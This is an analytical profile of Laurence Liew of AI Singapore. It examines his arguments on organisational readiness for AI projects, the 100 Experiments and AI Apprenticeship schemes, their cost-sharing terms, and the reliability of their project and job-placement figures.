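# Laurence Liew of AI Singapore: his views on AI adoption, talent and responsible AI

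## Who Laurence Liew is and what AI Singapore does

Laurence Liew is the Director of AI Innovation at AI Singapore (AISG), the national artificial intelligence programme that Singapore launched in May 2017. His part of the programme aims to get companies and public agencies using AI, and he has built it around two schemes. In 100 Experiments (100E), an organisation brings a problem, shares the cost and gets a working first version of an AI system built with AISG engineers. The AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP) trains Singaporeans full-time for about nine months to become AI engineers. Most of Liew's public arguments about AI come from his experience running these schemes.

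### From Linux to AI Singapore

Liew studied mechanical engineering at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and took a master's degree there in knowledge engineering, which involves putting expert knowledge into software. According to GovInsider's 2018 interview *Singapore’s plan to get ahead on AI*, he set up the country's first AI lab with the telephone company SingTel in the 1990s.

He then spent most of two decades bringing computing technology developed elsewhere to Singapore. According to the university biography in Coursalytics' *Laurence Liew*, he began in 1999 with Linux, a free operating system, as the first Asia-Pacific partner and authorised training centre of Red Hat, an American company that sells a supported version of it. In 2001 he built a computing cluster (ordinary machines linked to work as one) for a government research institute, and he and his team later built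 most of the early clusters at three Singapore universities. A national pilot of grid computing, which pools machines across institutions, followed in 2003, and a commercial cloud service in 2007. According to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Laurence Liew*, he also founded Scalable Systems and directed research and development at Platform Computing during these years.

His last job before AISG was at Revolution Analytics, which sold a commercial version of R, the open-source language statisticians use to analyse data. From 2011 he built up its business in Asia and a development team in Singapore. The team's work included putting the company's version of R in the cloud, according to ISC High Performance's conference biography, *Laurence Liew*. Microsoft bought the company in 2015.

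The "firsts" credited to Liew come from biographies of the kind that employers and conference organisers print, so they deserve a little caution. But it is clear enough that he took tools that others had invented and that already worked elsewhere, many of them open source, taught local engineers to run them and persuaded organisations to use them. His job since 2017 has been much the same, which probably helps explain why he treats AI as a problem of adoption much more than of research.

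### What the government set up

Liew joined AISG in June 2017, according to The Org's *Laurence Liew*, about a month after the launch. By then the government had decided the programme's purpose. The National Research Foundation promised in its launch press release, *AI.SG* (2017), to invest up to S$150 million over five years. Five other public bodies joined it as partners, including the Economic Development Board and the agency that runs information systems for public healthcare.

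The programme had three aims. First, AISG was to use AI on large social problems, such as rush-hour traffic and the care of an ageing population. Second, it was to fund deeper research, for example into AI systems that can explain their outputs. Third, it was to spread the use of AI in industry, with a target of 100 projects that solved real problems for users, starting in finance, healthcare and city management. Liew became responsible for the third aim, and the name 100 Experiments comes from its target. The economic reasoning, given in an annex to the release, was that AI specialists and infrastructure are expensive and most Singapore companies could not afford to assemble their own team.

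The S$150 million was an opening commitment, not the total cost of AISG to date. According to the Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore*, the foundation has continued to support the programme under two successive five-year research plans, RIE 2020 and RIE 2025. NUS has hosted AISG from early on, and the website AI Singapore was building in August 2026 lists Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as a second host.

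The leadership also changed that summer. Ho Teck Hua, executive chairman since AISG's founding, stepped down on 30 June 2026, and Christian Wolfrum, the provost of NTU, took over the next day. *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), credits AISG with more than 300 AI projects and close to 500 trained Singaporean engineers. MDDI now drives AISG together with the research foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). On his appointment, Wolfrum called for companies that build AI into the core of their products and for a workforce able to build with it. Liew has been asking for much the same since 2017, so the appointment does not appear to change the direction of his part of AISG.

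### Who runs what

AI Singapore divides its work into six pillars. The names of the research, governance and technology heads come from *Anchoring Deep National Capabilities in AI*, a set of slides by the programme's director of operations, Teddy-Ang (2023). They may have changed since.

| Pillar | What it does | Head, with the latest year on record |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Grants and PhD fellowships for basic AI research | Bryan Low (2023) |
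| Governance | Research on fairness, accountability, safety and liability | Simon Chesterman (2023) |
| Technology | Competitions and large grants for work on national problems | Ng See Kiong (2023) |
| Innovation | 100E, AIAP, the AI Readiness Index, work on standards | Laurence Liew (2026) |
| Products | SEA-LION and other open-source tools | Leslie Teo (2026) |
| Talent Development | Courses and contests for pupils, students and working adults | Koo Seng Meng (2026) |

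The technology pillar ran a "Grand Challenge" that asked research teams to help clinics slow or stop the progression of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol by 20 per cent within five years. Three teams entered the first stage and competed for S$20 million in the second, which a group at NUS won. Liew's pillar, by contrast, runs smaller, shorter projects, each tackling one problem for one organisation.

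His two main schemes, AIAP and 100E, depend on each other. AIAP apprentices start with coursework, then spend most of their training on a 100E project. The company gets extra engineers, and the apprentice gets to work on a real problem with real data, quite possibly for a future employer. Liew described the arrangement this way in GovTech's *Can't find local AI talent?* (2017), a report of a talk he gave seven months after the launch. "AI Singapore is not here to dictate what projects Singapore should undertake," he said; its role was to match companies with people who could do the work.

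Biographies of Liew tend to credit him with more of the talent work than he now runs. OECD's *Laurence Liew*, which the organisers of a December 2024 summit printed, credits him with LearnAI, a set of courses that has reached more than 200,000 Singaporeans. The courses teach AI literacy, a general understanding of what AI does and how to use it. They once belonged to Liew's pillar, AI Innovation, where Singapore FinTech Festival's *Koo Sengmeng* lists Koo as a senior deputy director leading the talent and certification team. Koo has since become director of a separate Talent Development pillar. Liew still runs the advanced part of the talent work, the apprenticeship that trains people to become engineers.

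Liew talks about responsible AI as the official in charge of adoption, who wants companies to deploy AI and sees trust as a condition for that. Governance was never his pillar, and other people are responsible for AISG's research on who should pay when an AI system causes harm or how to certify that a system is safe.

### SEA-LION

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), the AISG product best known abroad, is also not Liew's. It is a family of open language models for the region's languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Work on it started in 2023. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister of state Tan (2025) said it is one of two national models in a S$70 million government programme.

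AISG builds its current models by taking a large open model from elsewhere and training it further on Southeast Asian text. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes the result as a regional layer on top of global models. In November 2025 AISG switched from Meta's models to Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained the new version on a further 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The May 2026 release, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, still has Qwen in its name.

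SEA-LION belongs to the products pillar, whose senior director is Leslie Teo. Teo trained as an economist, worked at the International Monetary Fund and was chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, before moving into data science in 2019, according to AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo*. He also sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to his author page at The Business Times, *Leslie Teo*.

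Liew and Teo are easy to confuse because both speak for AISG and some of their opinions are close. The "top official" in The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026) is Teo, who warned that Singapore risks turning out certified users of AI when it also needs people who can build it. The model is also Teo's. Liew, who has run a programme for builders since 2018, would likely agree with the warning.

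### Roles outside AI Singapore

Two of Liew's international titles have become inflated or out of date as they passed from one biography to the next.

The first concerns the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body where officials and experts work together on AI policy. Liew co-chaired its working group on innovation and commercialisation with Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of the French association Hub France IA, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*. *Can AI Strengthen Public Institutions Without Undermining Trust?*, an interview by Toczauer (2026), introduces him more broadly as "GPAI Co-Chair". The group studied how to move AI research into products, especially in small and medium-sized firms. Liew also co-chaired its committee on AI adoption by such firms, according to The Gradient's *Laurence Liew*, the notes to a podcast interview.

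It is doubtful that he still holds the post. GPAI merged with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in mid-2024, and the working group's latest listed report dates from that spring. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* sets out a council, a plenary, a steering group and an expert community for the merged body. The working group could have continued within the expert community, and Liew's biography for the December 2024 summit still listed him as the group's co-chair. After that, the title appears only in introductions like Toczauer's.

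The second title, former chairman of the AI Technical Committee, refers to a Singaporean committee. The Org mistakenly places it "at the International Organization for Standardization" (ISO), the Geneva body that publishes international standards. An article that Liew signed as the committee's chairman, Cheong and Liew, in *Quality & Standards*, places it under the IT Standards Committee of the Singapore Standards Council. The mistake is understandable because the committee, formed in July 2019, represents Singapore in the ISO subcommittee that writes AI standards, as AI Singapore's *AI Standards* explains. It also recommends which international standards Singapore should adopt. Liew is no longer its chairman. The list that IMDA updated in July 2026 gives the co-chairs as Gerry Chng of the accounting firm KPMG and Liew's AISG colleague Koo.

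### What he has written and said

Liew's public record is fairly large and rather repetitive. It includes a 2018 essay, articles on AISG's websites from 2019 to 2023, a book, and talks and interviews from 2017 to 2026. The articles come in bursts. Six of the twelve most recent on his author page date from August 2023, when AIAP turned five, and most of those six describe the apprenticeship or 100E.

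Liew wrote *AI-First Nation: A Blueprint for Policy Makers and Organisation Leaders* with AI assistance, and it was out by the end of 2024. According to the blurb in Blue Vase Books' *AI-First Nation*, the book chronicles AISG's programmes and offers them as a model for others. Liew told a webinar for a Nepalese audience that the book came from a need to document what had been happening in Singapore, and he advised developing countries to start by growing local talent, according to the summary in NIICE's *In Conversation with the Author* (2025).

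Liew said almost none of this to a sceptical interviewer. *The AI Readiness Index* is a podcast by Squirro, a company that sells AI software. *How AI Is Reinforcing Singapore’s Global Competitiveness* appeared on The Place Brand Observer, a site about the reputation of places, and included a question about which parts of Singapore's AI scene remain underappreciated. Toczauer gets more detail from Liew, including a blunt account of how projects go wrong, but does not ask how many of the 300 or so projects in 100E fell short or what happened to the finished systems.

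Liew is also an official who designed AIAP and still partly runs it, so he is judging his own work when he says that the programme succeeds. Many of the figures he quotes are AISG's own and are worth checking against other sources where they exist. There is less reason to dismiss what he says about failure, since few people have watched so many organisations attempt an AI project, and an official promoting a programme gains little by dwelling on projects that stall.

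Liew has repeatedly made the same three arguments over nine years. The first is that AI projects fail mainly because the organisation was not ready, with no committed leader, no usable data or nobody to maintain the system, and only rarely because the AI did not work. The second is that a country short of AI engineers should train its own, drawing on people from well outside computer science, and treat them as infrastructure, like computing power or capital. The third is that governance should make responsible AI something companies and countries can compete on, through principles, testing and international standards rather than a single sweeping AI law.

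## Why AI projects fail: Liew's case for organisational readiness

In *Can AI Strengthen Public Institutions Without Undermining Trust?*, Liew says of the 100E projects, "The AI is rarely what fails. It's the readiness around it." He was blunter in an older interview, The Peak's *How to boost AI ecosystem for Singapore to become Smart Nation*: "It's always about the people, never about technology."

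Liew describes a typical failure roughly as follows. A company has an enthusiastic executive and a budget, and is confident it has the data. Once the project starts, the executive disappears. The data turns out to be spread across fifteen spreadsheets and three old computer systems, and the IT department is too busy to help. A project can fail this way without a bad model, and the team may never get far enough to find out whether the model was any good.

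In his experience, the projects that work have a leader who stays involved after the launch, data that people can use, engineers who can turn a prototype into a running system, and someone in the business who owns the problem. In government, he has seen the best results from fairly dull uses, such as sorting claims or predicting when infrastructure will need maintenance. 100E works on the principle that if most causes of failure are visible before anyone trains a model, it makes sense to look for them first and turn away organisations that are not ready.

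Liew estimates that deploying AI in public systems is "20 percent modeling and 80 percent organization, data, governance ...". He does not explain how he reached these figures or whether they refer to hours, money or risk, so they are best read as a rule of thumb. His own work plan for a 100E project also suggests that modelling is the smaller part of the work. *Becoming an AI First Nation* (Liew, 2024) lists nine tasks, and only about three of them (preparing the model's inputs, training a first version and tuning it) are modelling in the usual sense.

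### Testing a company before the project

The AI Readiness Index (AIRI), AISG's questionnaire for sorting organisations, began as a way to save Liew's time. *How a 15-minute survey helped Singapore become an AI superpower* (2025) reports that he told an investors' conference he had spent too long in 2018 and 2019 on companies whose talks with AISG led nowhere. "It was a very selfish reason," he said. AISG opened the questionnaire to everyone in 2021.

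The second version, which AI Singapore used until 2025, has five pillars divided into twelve dimensions. Organisational readiness covers management support, AI literacy, AI talent, employees' acceptance of AI and a culture of experimentation. Ethics and governance covers safeguards for users and risk grading. Business value depends on having a suitable use for AI, and data readiness depends on having accurate records in one consistent place. Infrastructure means having enough computing power and storage.

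Liew considers the organisational pillar, which accounts for five of the twelve dimensions, the most important. He includes employees in it because they may resist AI. He pointed to American port workers who went on strike over automation and warned the investors that companies which do not first educate their staff about AI are "going to get a revolt".

An organisation's average score puts it in one of four classes. The advice for each class below combines AI Singapore's launch announcement, *New AI Readiness Index Framework to Increase Awareness & Boost AI Adoption*, with its current guidance, *AI Readiness Index (AIRI)*.

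| Class | Score | What the organisation can do | What AISG advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Unaware | Below 2.5 | May have heard of AI but does not know its uses | Raise AI literacy, budget for a first project and buy a ready-made product |
| AI Aware | 2.5 to 3.4 | Identifies uses and buys AI products sensibly | Form a project team and choose a good use case, with an outside supplier if necessary |
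| AI Ready | 3.5 to 4.5 | Fits an existing trained model into its products or processes | Expand the project team into an engineering team that can run several projects |
| AI Competent | Above 4.5 | Builds custom AI for its own needs | Deepen its capabilities further |

AISG does not want every organisation to aim for the highest level of AI readiness. A law firm that needs a customer-service chatbot should buy one, and consider building its own system only for something central to its business, such as reviewing cases. The current version of AIRI, which an independent body maintains, has fifteen dimensions, a new scale and a fifth class, AI Catalyst, for organisations that help others. It recommends AI Ready as the target for most organisations. AISG tells organisations to work on their weakest dimension first. Where scores tie, it applies Liew's argument by putting leadership first and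 infrastructure last.

According to AI Singapore's *AI Practitioner Handbook*, whose introduction Liew signed, 100E accepts only AI Ready companies. AI Singapore advises companies to be AI Competent before they develop custom AI, so 100E in effect lends AI Ready companies the engineers they lack.

A questionnaire can be unreliable here because the person who fills it in may be the same executive who is sure that the company has the data. Liew therefore also requires the company to build a baseline model on its own data before AISG commits any resources. A baseline is a simple first version that later versions have to beat. "If they cannot get to a baseline, they are not ready," he says. To build even a crude model, the company has to find its data and put somebody to work on it.

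### From data to handover

Companies can only bring problems to 100E that no commercial product solves. AISG assigns each approved project a full-time team of four to six engineers, including apprentices, and a project manager. Liew contrasts this with a university professor who might look at a company's project once a month.

Under the 2024 plan, the work takes seven months. The engineers first study the field and talk to the sponsor, then assemble the data, look for gaps and clean it. They choose which features of the data the model will use, train their own baseline model, and build the pipeline, the software that feeds data to the model and passes on its results. The company tries this pipeline in a test environment while the model is still crude, so that problems connecting it to other systems show up early. The engineers concentrate on improving the model only after this trial. They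 finish by running more tests, writing documentation and walking through the code with the people who will take it over.

The company then owns the result outright, although AISG keeps the new intellectual property available for research. The company also has to maintain the system by watching for drift (a loss of accuracy as the world changes), retraining the model on new data and fitting updates into daily work. A separate track handles harder problems, with a university or public research team leading the project for 12 to 18 months. On this track, the company shares ownership with the research institution unless it raises its cash contribution to 50 per cent.

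Liew's 2024 slide on the terms lists the company's share as $180,000, with 30 per cent in cash and 70 per cent in kind. AI Singapore's *FAQs*, updated in January 2024, list its own S$180,000 grant and the company's staff time, worth at least S$126,000, which is 70 per cent of S$180,000. The other 30 per cent is S$54,000, but the cash payment listed is S$75,816 because it includes indirect research costs and sales tax. The two cash figures match exactly if indirect costs add 30 per cent and tax then adds 8 per cent.

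Two shares of S$180,000 make a project worth S$360,000. This matches an older programme page, where AI Singapore valued projects at between $360,000 and $660,000. The higher figure is twice the S$330,000 grant for the research track. So the 1:1 rule Liew describes applies to the value of each side's contribution. By 2025, each share had fallen to S$150,000 for a six-month project, with the company contributing S$45,000 in cash and S$105,000 in staff time.

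Liew says the matching rule "turns curiosity into commitment". The cash probably does little to secure that commitment, at least for a multinational, since S$45,000 is only 15 per cent of the project's value. The staff time seems more important, because a manager has to release people for half a year, which is hard to arrange without an active sponsor. Other parts of the government reason similarly. MDDI told parliament that it requires co-payment so that companies have a stake in a project's success. Under a newer scheme, described in DISG's *ECI Factsheet* (2026), companies pay 30 per cent of their consulting costs and commit staff for about six months.

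### How many projects, and how many still run

Liew's slides also give three unlabelled numbers for 100E as of January 2024, 822, 133 and 80. These are almost certainly the numbers of companies engaged, projects approved and projects completed. AISG's programme page had counters with those labels, and the handbook gives earlier figures in the same order: more than 600 companies engaged, more than 100 projects approved and more than 50 completed. Slides from Teddy-Ang two months before Liew's show 117 and 73, which fit projects approved and completed, and a sum of more than $60 million. If that sum is the combined value of the 117 approved projects, the average is a little over $500,000, within the range AISG gave.

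About one in six companies that talked to AISG therefore got a project approved. Of the 133 approved projects, 53 were not complete, and the slide does not separate those still under way from those that had stopped.

The figure of "more than 300" is harder to reconcile with this. *100 Experiments*, AI Singapore's current programme page, reports over 300 completed projects. Toczauer's interview repeats the number, but the biography of Liew printed with it gives "over 100" for 100E. AISG took about six years to complete the first 80. To pass 300 by mid-2026, it would have had to complete another 220 in two and a half years, nearly seven times as fast, and well exceed the target of 200 it set in 2020. The most likely explanation is a broader count. AISG also runs short industry projects of up to four months and a three-month version of 100E that ends in a proof of concept, and the ministry credited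 AISG as a whole when it used the 300 figure this summer. Until AISG publishes a breakdown, 80 full projects by January 2024 is the safer number.

None of these figures measures how many systems are still in use. Liew says that every project "has to go into deployment", and AI Singapore describes teams putting the model into production by the final month. But the last step in his 2024 work plan is a handover for "further iteration or deployment", which suggests that some systems go live later, if at all. The only deployment count comes from the 2021 launch of AIRI, when AI Singapore reported 37 solutions in development and 29 in deployment, a total of 66. Smart Nation, the government's digital programme, put the number of companies supported that year at more than 70. Either AI Singapore had shelved almost no projects, or it counted systems it had only just handed over as "in deployment".

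Individual cases show lasting use. AI Singapore's *Accelerating AI with 100E* describes three projects from 2019. A dental start-up, EM2AI, built a system that reads X-rays and fills in patients' charts, and by 2023 more than 150 clinics in Singapore and Malaysia had it. IBM cut the time for a mainframe quality check from a week to an hour. The insurer Sompo expected its fraud detector to save $200,000 to $300,000 a year by the third year. Liew wants each project to return at least three times the S$150,000 of public money it receives, and at that rate Sompo would reach his target in about two years. AISG chose these examples because they went well, so they don't show how the typical project turned out.

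### Whether the vetting shapes what Liew sees

Liew's evidence comes from companies that AISG selected, which probably makes his claim look stronger than it is. The baseline test removes projects whose data cannot support a useful model, so the AI will rarely be what fails in the remaining ones, even if AI often fails in projects generally. A well-run company may also fail to reach a baseline because its data does not predict what it wants to know. Liew would call that company unready, but it seems more natural to say that AI did not suit the problem.

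The bias runs the other way too, because AISG also turns away the most disorganised companies. Liew still describes sponsors who disappear after the kickoff. If that happens at companies that passed a readiness check and agreed to pay half, it is presumably more common at companies that nobody checked.

His sample also includes few small and medium-sized firms that wanted AI for their own use. In Teddy-Ang's breakdown, they made up 1 per cent of sponsors, or one or two projects. About half the sponsors were solution providers, which sell technology to others, and most of the rest were multinationals and public agencies. So Liew has seen much more of how government agencies and large companies struggle with AI than of how ordinary small businesses do, at least inside projects.

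Surveys of companies outside 100E support his view that most projects disappoint. Koh (2026), in *AI deployment has ‘stalled’ for most Asia companies*, reports that about 90 per cent of organisations in Asia have begun to adopt AI, but 71 per cent struggle to move pilots into production and 1 per cent have fully embedded it. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, cites a 2025 McKinsey survey which found that most businesses are still experimenting and few see returns across the whole company. Even so, the share of small and medium-sized firms in Singapore using AI rose from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

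The surveys contain much less about why projects fail. The one Koh reports comes from a data-centre company, and its title attributes failure to a gap in infrastructure, the pillar AIRI puts last. An opinion article on Singapore Law Watch is closer to Liew's view. It cites an MIT study in which 95 per cent of companies stalled, and argues that they treated AI as something to acquire, while the successful 5 per cent treated it as something to operate. This is the article's interpretation of the study, and it does not rule out other causes, such as a badly chosen use or an inadequate model.

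*From CPF Board to Seatrium, some Singapore organisations lead AI race* (Chng, 2026) describes one of the few organisations that do report gains, the CPF Board, which runs Singapore's compulsory pension savings. The board gave its staff AI tools before trying to change its services, and counts their support as part of the benefit. This fits Liew's view of employees quite well, although it is one organisation's account of its own success, given at a Microsoft event.

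Liew's claim would be easier to test if "readiness" covered less. AIRI includes leadership, staff, data, infrastructure, ethics and the business case, so almost any failure outside the model counts as a failure of readiness. AISG could compare companies' AIRI scores with how their projects turned out, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison, and 100E admits few low scorers. Liew is probably right that organisational trouble is common and easy to check for. The stronger claim, that the AI itself rarely causes the failure, may be true mostly of projects that have already passed his tests.

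### Public money and a shared model

Liew wants funders to pay as much attention to outcomes as he wants companies to. In Thian's *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven*, he says funders may expect many projects, which is not always necessary or practical. A new language model appears every other week, so a funder that measures results six months after a funding cycle will be measuring something out of date. He accepts that AISG has to answer to taxpayers but asks for more flexible targets.

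This is reasonable, though a little awkward for a programme that is named after its target and now advertises 300 projects. Flexible targets also make a programme harder to hold to account unless a firmer measure replaces the project count. The number of systems still running two years after handover would be a good measure, since Liew has spoken of "deployment over hype" to The Place Brand Observer.

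He applies a similar standard to AISG itself. He told Thian that it will have failed if it still has its present form in five years, because by then companies should be able to do this work themselves, faster and more cheaply. "We must work ourselves out of the job," he said. In a sign of some progress, more than 70 leading companies have set up AI centres in Singapore since the end of 2023, according to the NAIS update. But small firms are likely to need help longest, and 100E has hardly worked with them.

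Liew cites SEA-LION as an example of spending well. He says AISG put its effort into one open model that others can adapt, instead of building a separate language model for each use. The Indonesian technology group GoTo used SEA-LION as the base for its own model, Sahabat-AI, to handle Indonesian better in its Gojek app.

Others defend SEA-LION on grounds of sovereignty. In a CNA Today article on the website of the Economic Development Board (EDB), experts saw value in a model independent of external influences. Soon, of the accounting firm PwC, said every country needs AI trained on its own culture and language, and Kan, a professor at NUS, saw SEA-LION as a testbed for studying the values that models absorb. The article also questioned whether SEA-LION is a major achievement if the average person is unlikely to have heard of it. Hardoon, who runs an AI company, replied that people get excited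 about such work only when they encounter the results, perhaps years later.

Use seems a better test than fame for a model that developers build on, since people may use Gojek without ever learning which model is underneath. SEA-LION's record of use is respectable but thin. The government counts more than 60 deployments across the region, in fields including healthcare and finance, but doesn't give the number of users or how much each deployment relies on the model. The sovereignty argument has also weakened now that AISG builds SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen, which makes it only partly independent of a foreign company. Liew's argument about cost is less affected, because one shared model can save money whatever it is built on, provided that the big global models do not become just as good in Burmese or Tamil.

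## Training AI engineers instead of recruiting them

100E depends on a supply of engineers, and in 2017 AISG had four. Liew advertised for more and received around 300 résumés, ten of them from Singaporeans. He hired one of the ten. AIAP grew out of that recruitment drive. He first explained his reasoning in AI Singapore's *Want an AI Team?* in late 2019, and added the story of the résumés in *How Did AI Singapore Build a “200” Strong All-Singaporean AI Engineering Team* (Liew, 2021).

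AISG is publicly funded and based at a university, so it could not match what Google, Grab or Facebook paid for the same people. But Liew noticed that other employers were copying the big companies' job advertisements, which asked for a computing background and anything from two to ten years' experience. Recruiters were passing over a fair number of Singaporeans with degrees in engineering, finance, biology or economics who had taught themselves machine learning from online courses and practised on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests. These people had never worked on a real AI project, but AISG could offer them one through 100E. So Liew dropped the academic requirements and asked only that applicants be Singapore citizens and pass a technical test and an interview.

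Liew calls this a "blue ocean" strategy, a business-school term for going where there are no competitors. It worked well for AISG. By late 2019 the full-time engineering team had 21 people, 19 of them Singaporean, and another 36 to 50 apprentices worked beside them. The "200" in the title of the 2021 article is probably the number of people who had joined AIAP by then, not the size of the staff. AISG took in a batch of 25 apprentices every four months and planned to start the fifth batch in February 2020. At that rate, the eighth would have started in February 2021 and brought the total to 200.

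He also advises companies to train their own engineers. By 2019 he had met more than 300 companies that were keen on AI, and some still complained a year later that they could not find Singaporean engineers. He told them, "Grow your own timber." This is harder for a company than for AISG, which has public money for stipends and a stream of problems from other organisations for trainees to work on. A company also risks losing the engineers it trains to rivals.

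### Talent as infrastructure

A country has less reason than an employer to worry about losing the engineers it trains, because an engineer who moves from one Singaporean employer to another is still in Singapore. It can therefore treat engineers as infrastructure, paying for something that many organisations will use but that none has enough reason to provide alone. "The outflow into industry is the point, not a leakage problem," Liew says in *Can AI Strengthen Public Institutions Without Undermining Trust?*, adding that AISG deliberately trains more engineers than it can absorb. The comparison with infrastructure is limited because engineers can emigrate and their knowledge goes out of date faster than a road wears out.

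Liew thinks employers badly underestimate how many people could become AI engineers. "Everyone can learn to program," he says. "Not everyone has a passion for data." He says roughly 80 per cent of AIAP's 500 or so apprentices came from outside the usual computer science route, from fields such as psychology, law, accountancy, mechanical engineering and mathematics teaching.

The 80 per cent figure is good evidence against requiring a computer science degree, but weaker evidence that anyone can do the job, because these people could already program when they arrived and several of the fields he lists are heavily mathematical. AISG's field guide for applicants sets out 12 to 18 months of study to reach the entry standard. Someone starting from the beginning therefore needs about two years to become an AI engineer this way, and spends more than half of that time studying alone and unpaid.

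### How the apprenticeship works

AISG invites every eligible applicant to take the technical test. In an August 2023 article for AI Singapore, Liew wrote that if 200 people apply, usually about 100 submit the test, about 50 pass it, and about 25 get through the interview and receive an offer. AISG therefore accepts about 12.5 per cent of applicants, but about a quarter of those it assesses, since half of applicants don't submit the test.

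The process is slow. According to AI Singapore's *Kickstart Your AI Career* (2024), applications for the nineteenth batch opened at the end of October 2024, and the programme ran from late May 2025 to February 2026.

Liew described the nine-month programme in AI Singapore's *The AIAP (and 100E) Experience*. In 2023 the first two months were for "deep skilling", without lectures or classrooms. Apprentices worked through assignments and discussed them with mentors. They started with cleaning data and choosing features, moved on to neural networks for images and language, and finished with deployment, which means getting a model to run reliably where other people can use it. Many found this a shock. They had taught themselves the algorithms, but few had learned version control, testing or the other habits of professional software engineering.

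Most then spent seven months on a 100E project, while some built AISG's own tools. Each team had four to six full-time apprentices under one AI engineer, with a project manager who looked after three or four teams. Liew contrasts this with an internship, where a student may sit alone in a sponsor's office. AIAP teams work together at AISG and deal with a paying customer whose data is incomplete and who changes the requirements halfway through.

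The programme now lasts six or nine months and pays apprentices S$4,000 a month. Sponsors also cover the course fee, and apprentices pay an administration fee of S$817.50. According to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?*, apprentices must attend at least 95 per cent of the time, and anyone who drops out must repay the full sponsored value. If that includes the stipend, an apprentice who left after six months would owe at least S$24,000.

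AIAP has grown more slowly than Liew expected. In August 2023, in AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP’s Growth and Impact*, he counted over 300 graduates and expected to reach 100 to 150 a year in the near future. The ministry's figure of "close to 500" trained engineers in mid-2026 implies fewer than 70 a year since Liew's count. An industry version, AIAP(I), was meant to raise the numbers. Tech Edition's *Industry partnerships and talent schemes to drive GenAI adoption* (2025) reports that IMDA and AISG planned to train 300 people in this six-month course over two years from June 2025. A second course would train 100 working AI professionals as expert model builders, with help from the SEA-LION team.

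### What the job figures count

Liew says about 70 per cent of apprentices have a job offer before they finish. He gives one figure for what happens afterwards, NUS's recruitment notice *Information Session 2* (2026) contains another, and MDDI (2026) gave a third to parliament on 24 February.

| Figure | Given by | Jobs counted | Time limit | AISG's own hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Liew | "Roles", not further defined | Six months | Not separated |
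| Over 90% | NUS | AI roles | Six months | Not separated |
| Over 85% | MDDI | AI engineering-related roles across the economy | None given | Separate, the "remaining 15%" |

Liew's 99 per cent is very likely higher than the ministry's figure because it includes the graduates AISG hired itself, around 60 of the 400 or so in the ministry's count. If 15 per cent of graduates joined AISG, subtracting them leaves 84 per cent, about what the ministry reports for the rest of the economy.

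However, the two shares in the ministry's answer add up to 100%, which leaves no room for graduates who found no AI job or returned to another field. Perhaps rounding hid such people, or MDDI counted only graduates whose jobs AISG knew about. "AI engineering-related" is also a loose category. In 2023 AISG announced separate AIAP tracks for product managers, consultants and prompt engineers, as Liew explained in AI Singapore's *AIAP Widens Singapore’s AI Talent Pool to Fuel Inclusive Innovation*.

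Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked what share of each cohort in the last three years AISG or its affiliates had hired, what share of AISG's permanent staff were AIAP alumni, and what ensured that the placement rate reflected real demand rather than internal re-hiring. MDDI replied on 25 February with one sentence about the programme and a reference to its answer the day before to another member, He Ting Ru, who had asked whether a US$50 million investment in AI talent had met its objectives.

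The ministry gave Tiong only an average since 2018, which covered AISG alone. It did not give shares by cohort, provide figures for affiliates or for alumni among permanent staff, or name any safeguards.

AISG can properly hire its own apprentices. In 2019 Liew presented this as one of the programme's advantages, since apprentices have already spent nine months in the office and can start work at once. But the breakdown by cohort matters, because an average over eight years can hide a recent change. If companies hired fewer graduates in a bad year and AISG hired more, the overall placement rate would look just as high.

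Even a complete count would not measure the effect of the training. AIAP admits people who have studied on their own for a year or more and then passed a coding test and an interview. Many of them would presumably have found AI work eventually without it. AISG could get a reasonable estimate by following up the applicants who passed the test but narrowly failed the interview. If 70 per cent of them had AI jobs at the same point, the apprenticeship would account for perhaps 20 or 30 of the 99 percentage points.

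Results from other schemes are a poor substitute for that comparison. CNA's *Graduate industry traineeships* (2026) reports that nearly half of the trainees in a government scheme for fresh graduates found jobs after completing it. AIAP's placement rate is far higher, but its intake is also far more selective, so the gap is weak evidence of the quality of its teaching.

Liew has good reason to think the effect is real. By his account, the early apprentices had the ability but could not get hired without experience, which AIAP gave them. This would make the project more valuable than the coursework. Recent evidence on hiring fits this quite well. An interviewee in The Business Times' *AI reshaping and creating Singapore jobs* said that employers have enough people, but too few with the right mix of skills and experience. This was a problem for self-taught accountants in 2018 and now seems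 to be one for computing graduates too.

### AI literacy and vendors' courses

AIAP will never reach most of the workforce, and Liew thinks everyone else needs some AI education too. He told Thian that AISG used to focus on PhDs, then realised that excellent language models are not much use if 99 per cent of citizens do not know what to do with them. AISG therefore offers courses at three levels, from the introductory AI for Everyone, through AI for Industry, to AIAP. In 2021 it shortened AI for Everyone to a 20-minute video series in four languages, but it has had little money to publicise the series.

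Liew is much less keen on the free academies that technology companies run, which he sees as "a means to get customers onto their platforms". In his experience, learners spend six months on such a course, pass a multiple-choice test and then cannot apply what they learned, because they know where to click but not why the system behaves as it does. He also doubts that governments gain much in jobs or productivity from partnering with these companies. His evidence is his own conversations with learners, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. But companies do have the incentive he describes, since they have little reason to teach people to recognise when a competitor's product would suit them better.

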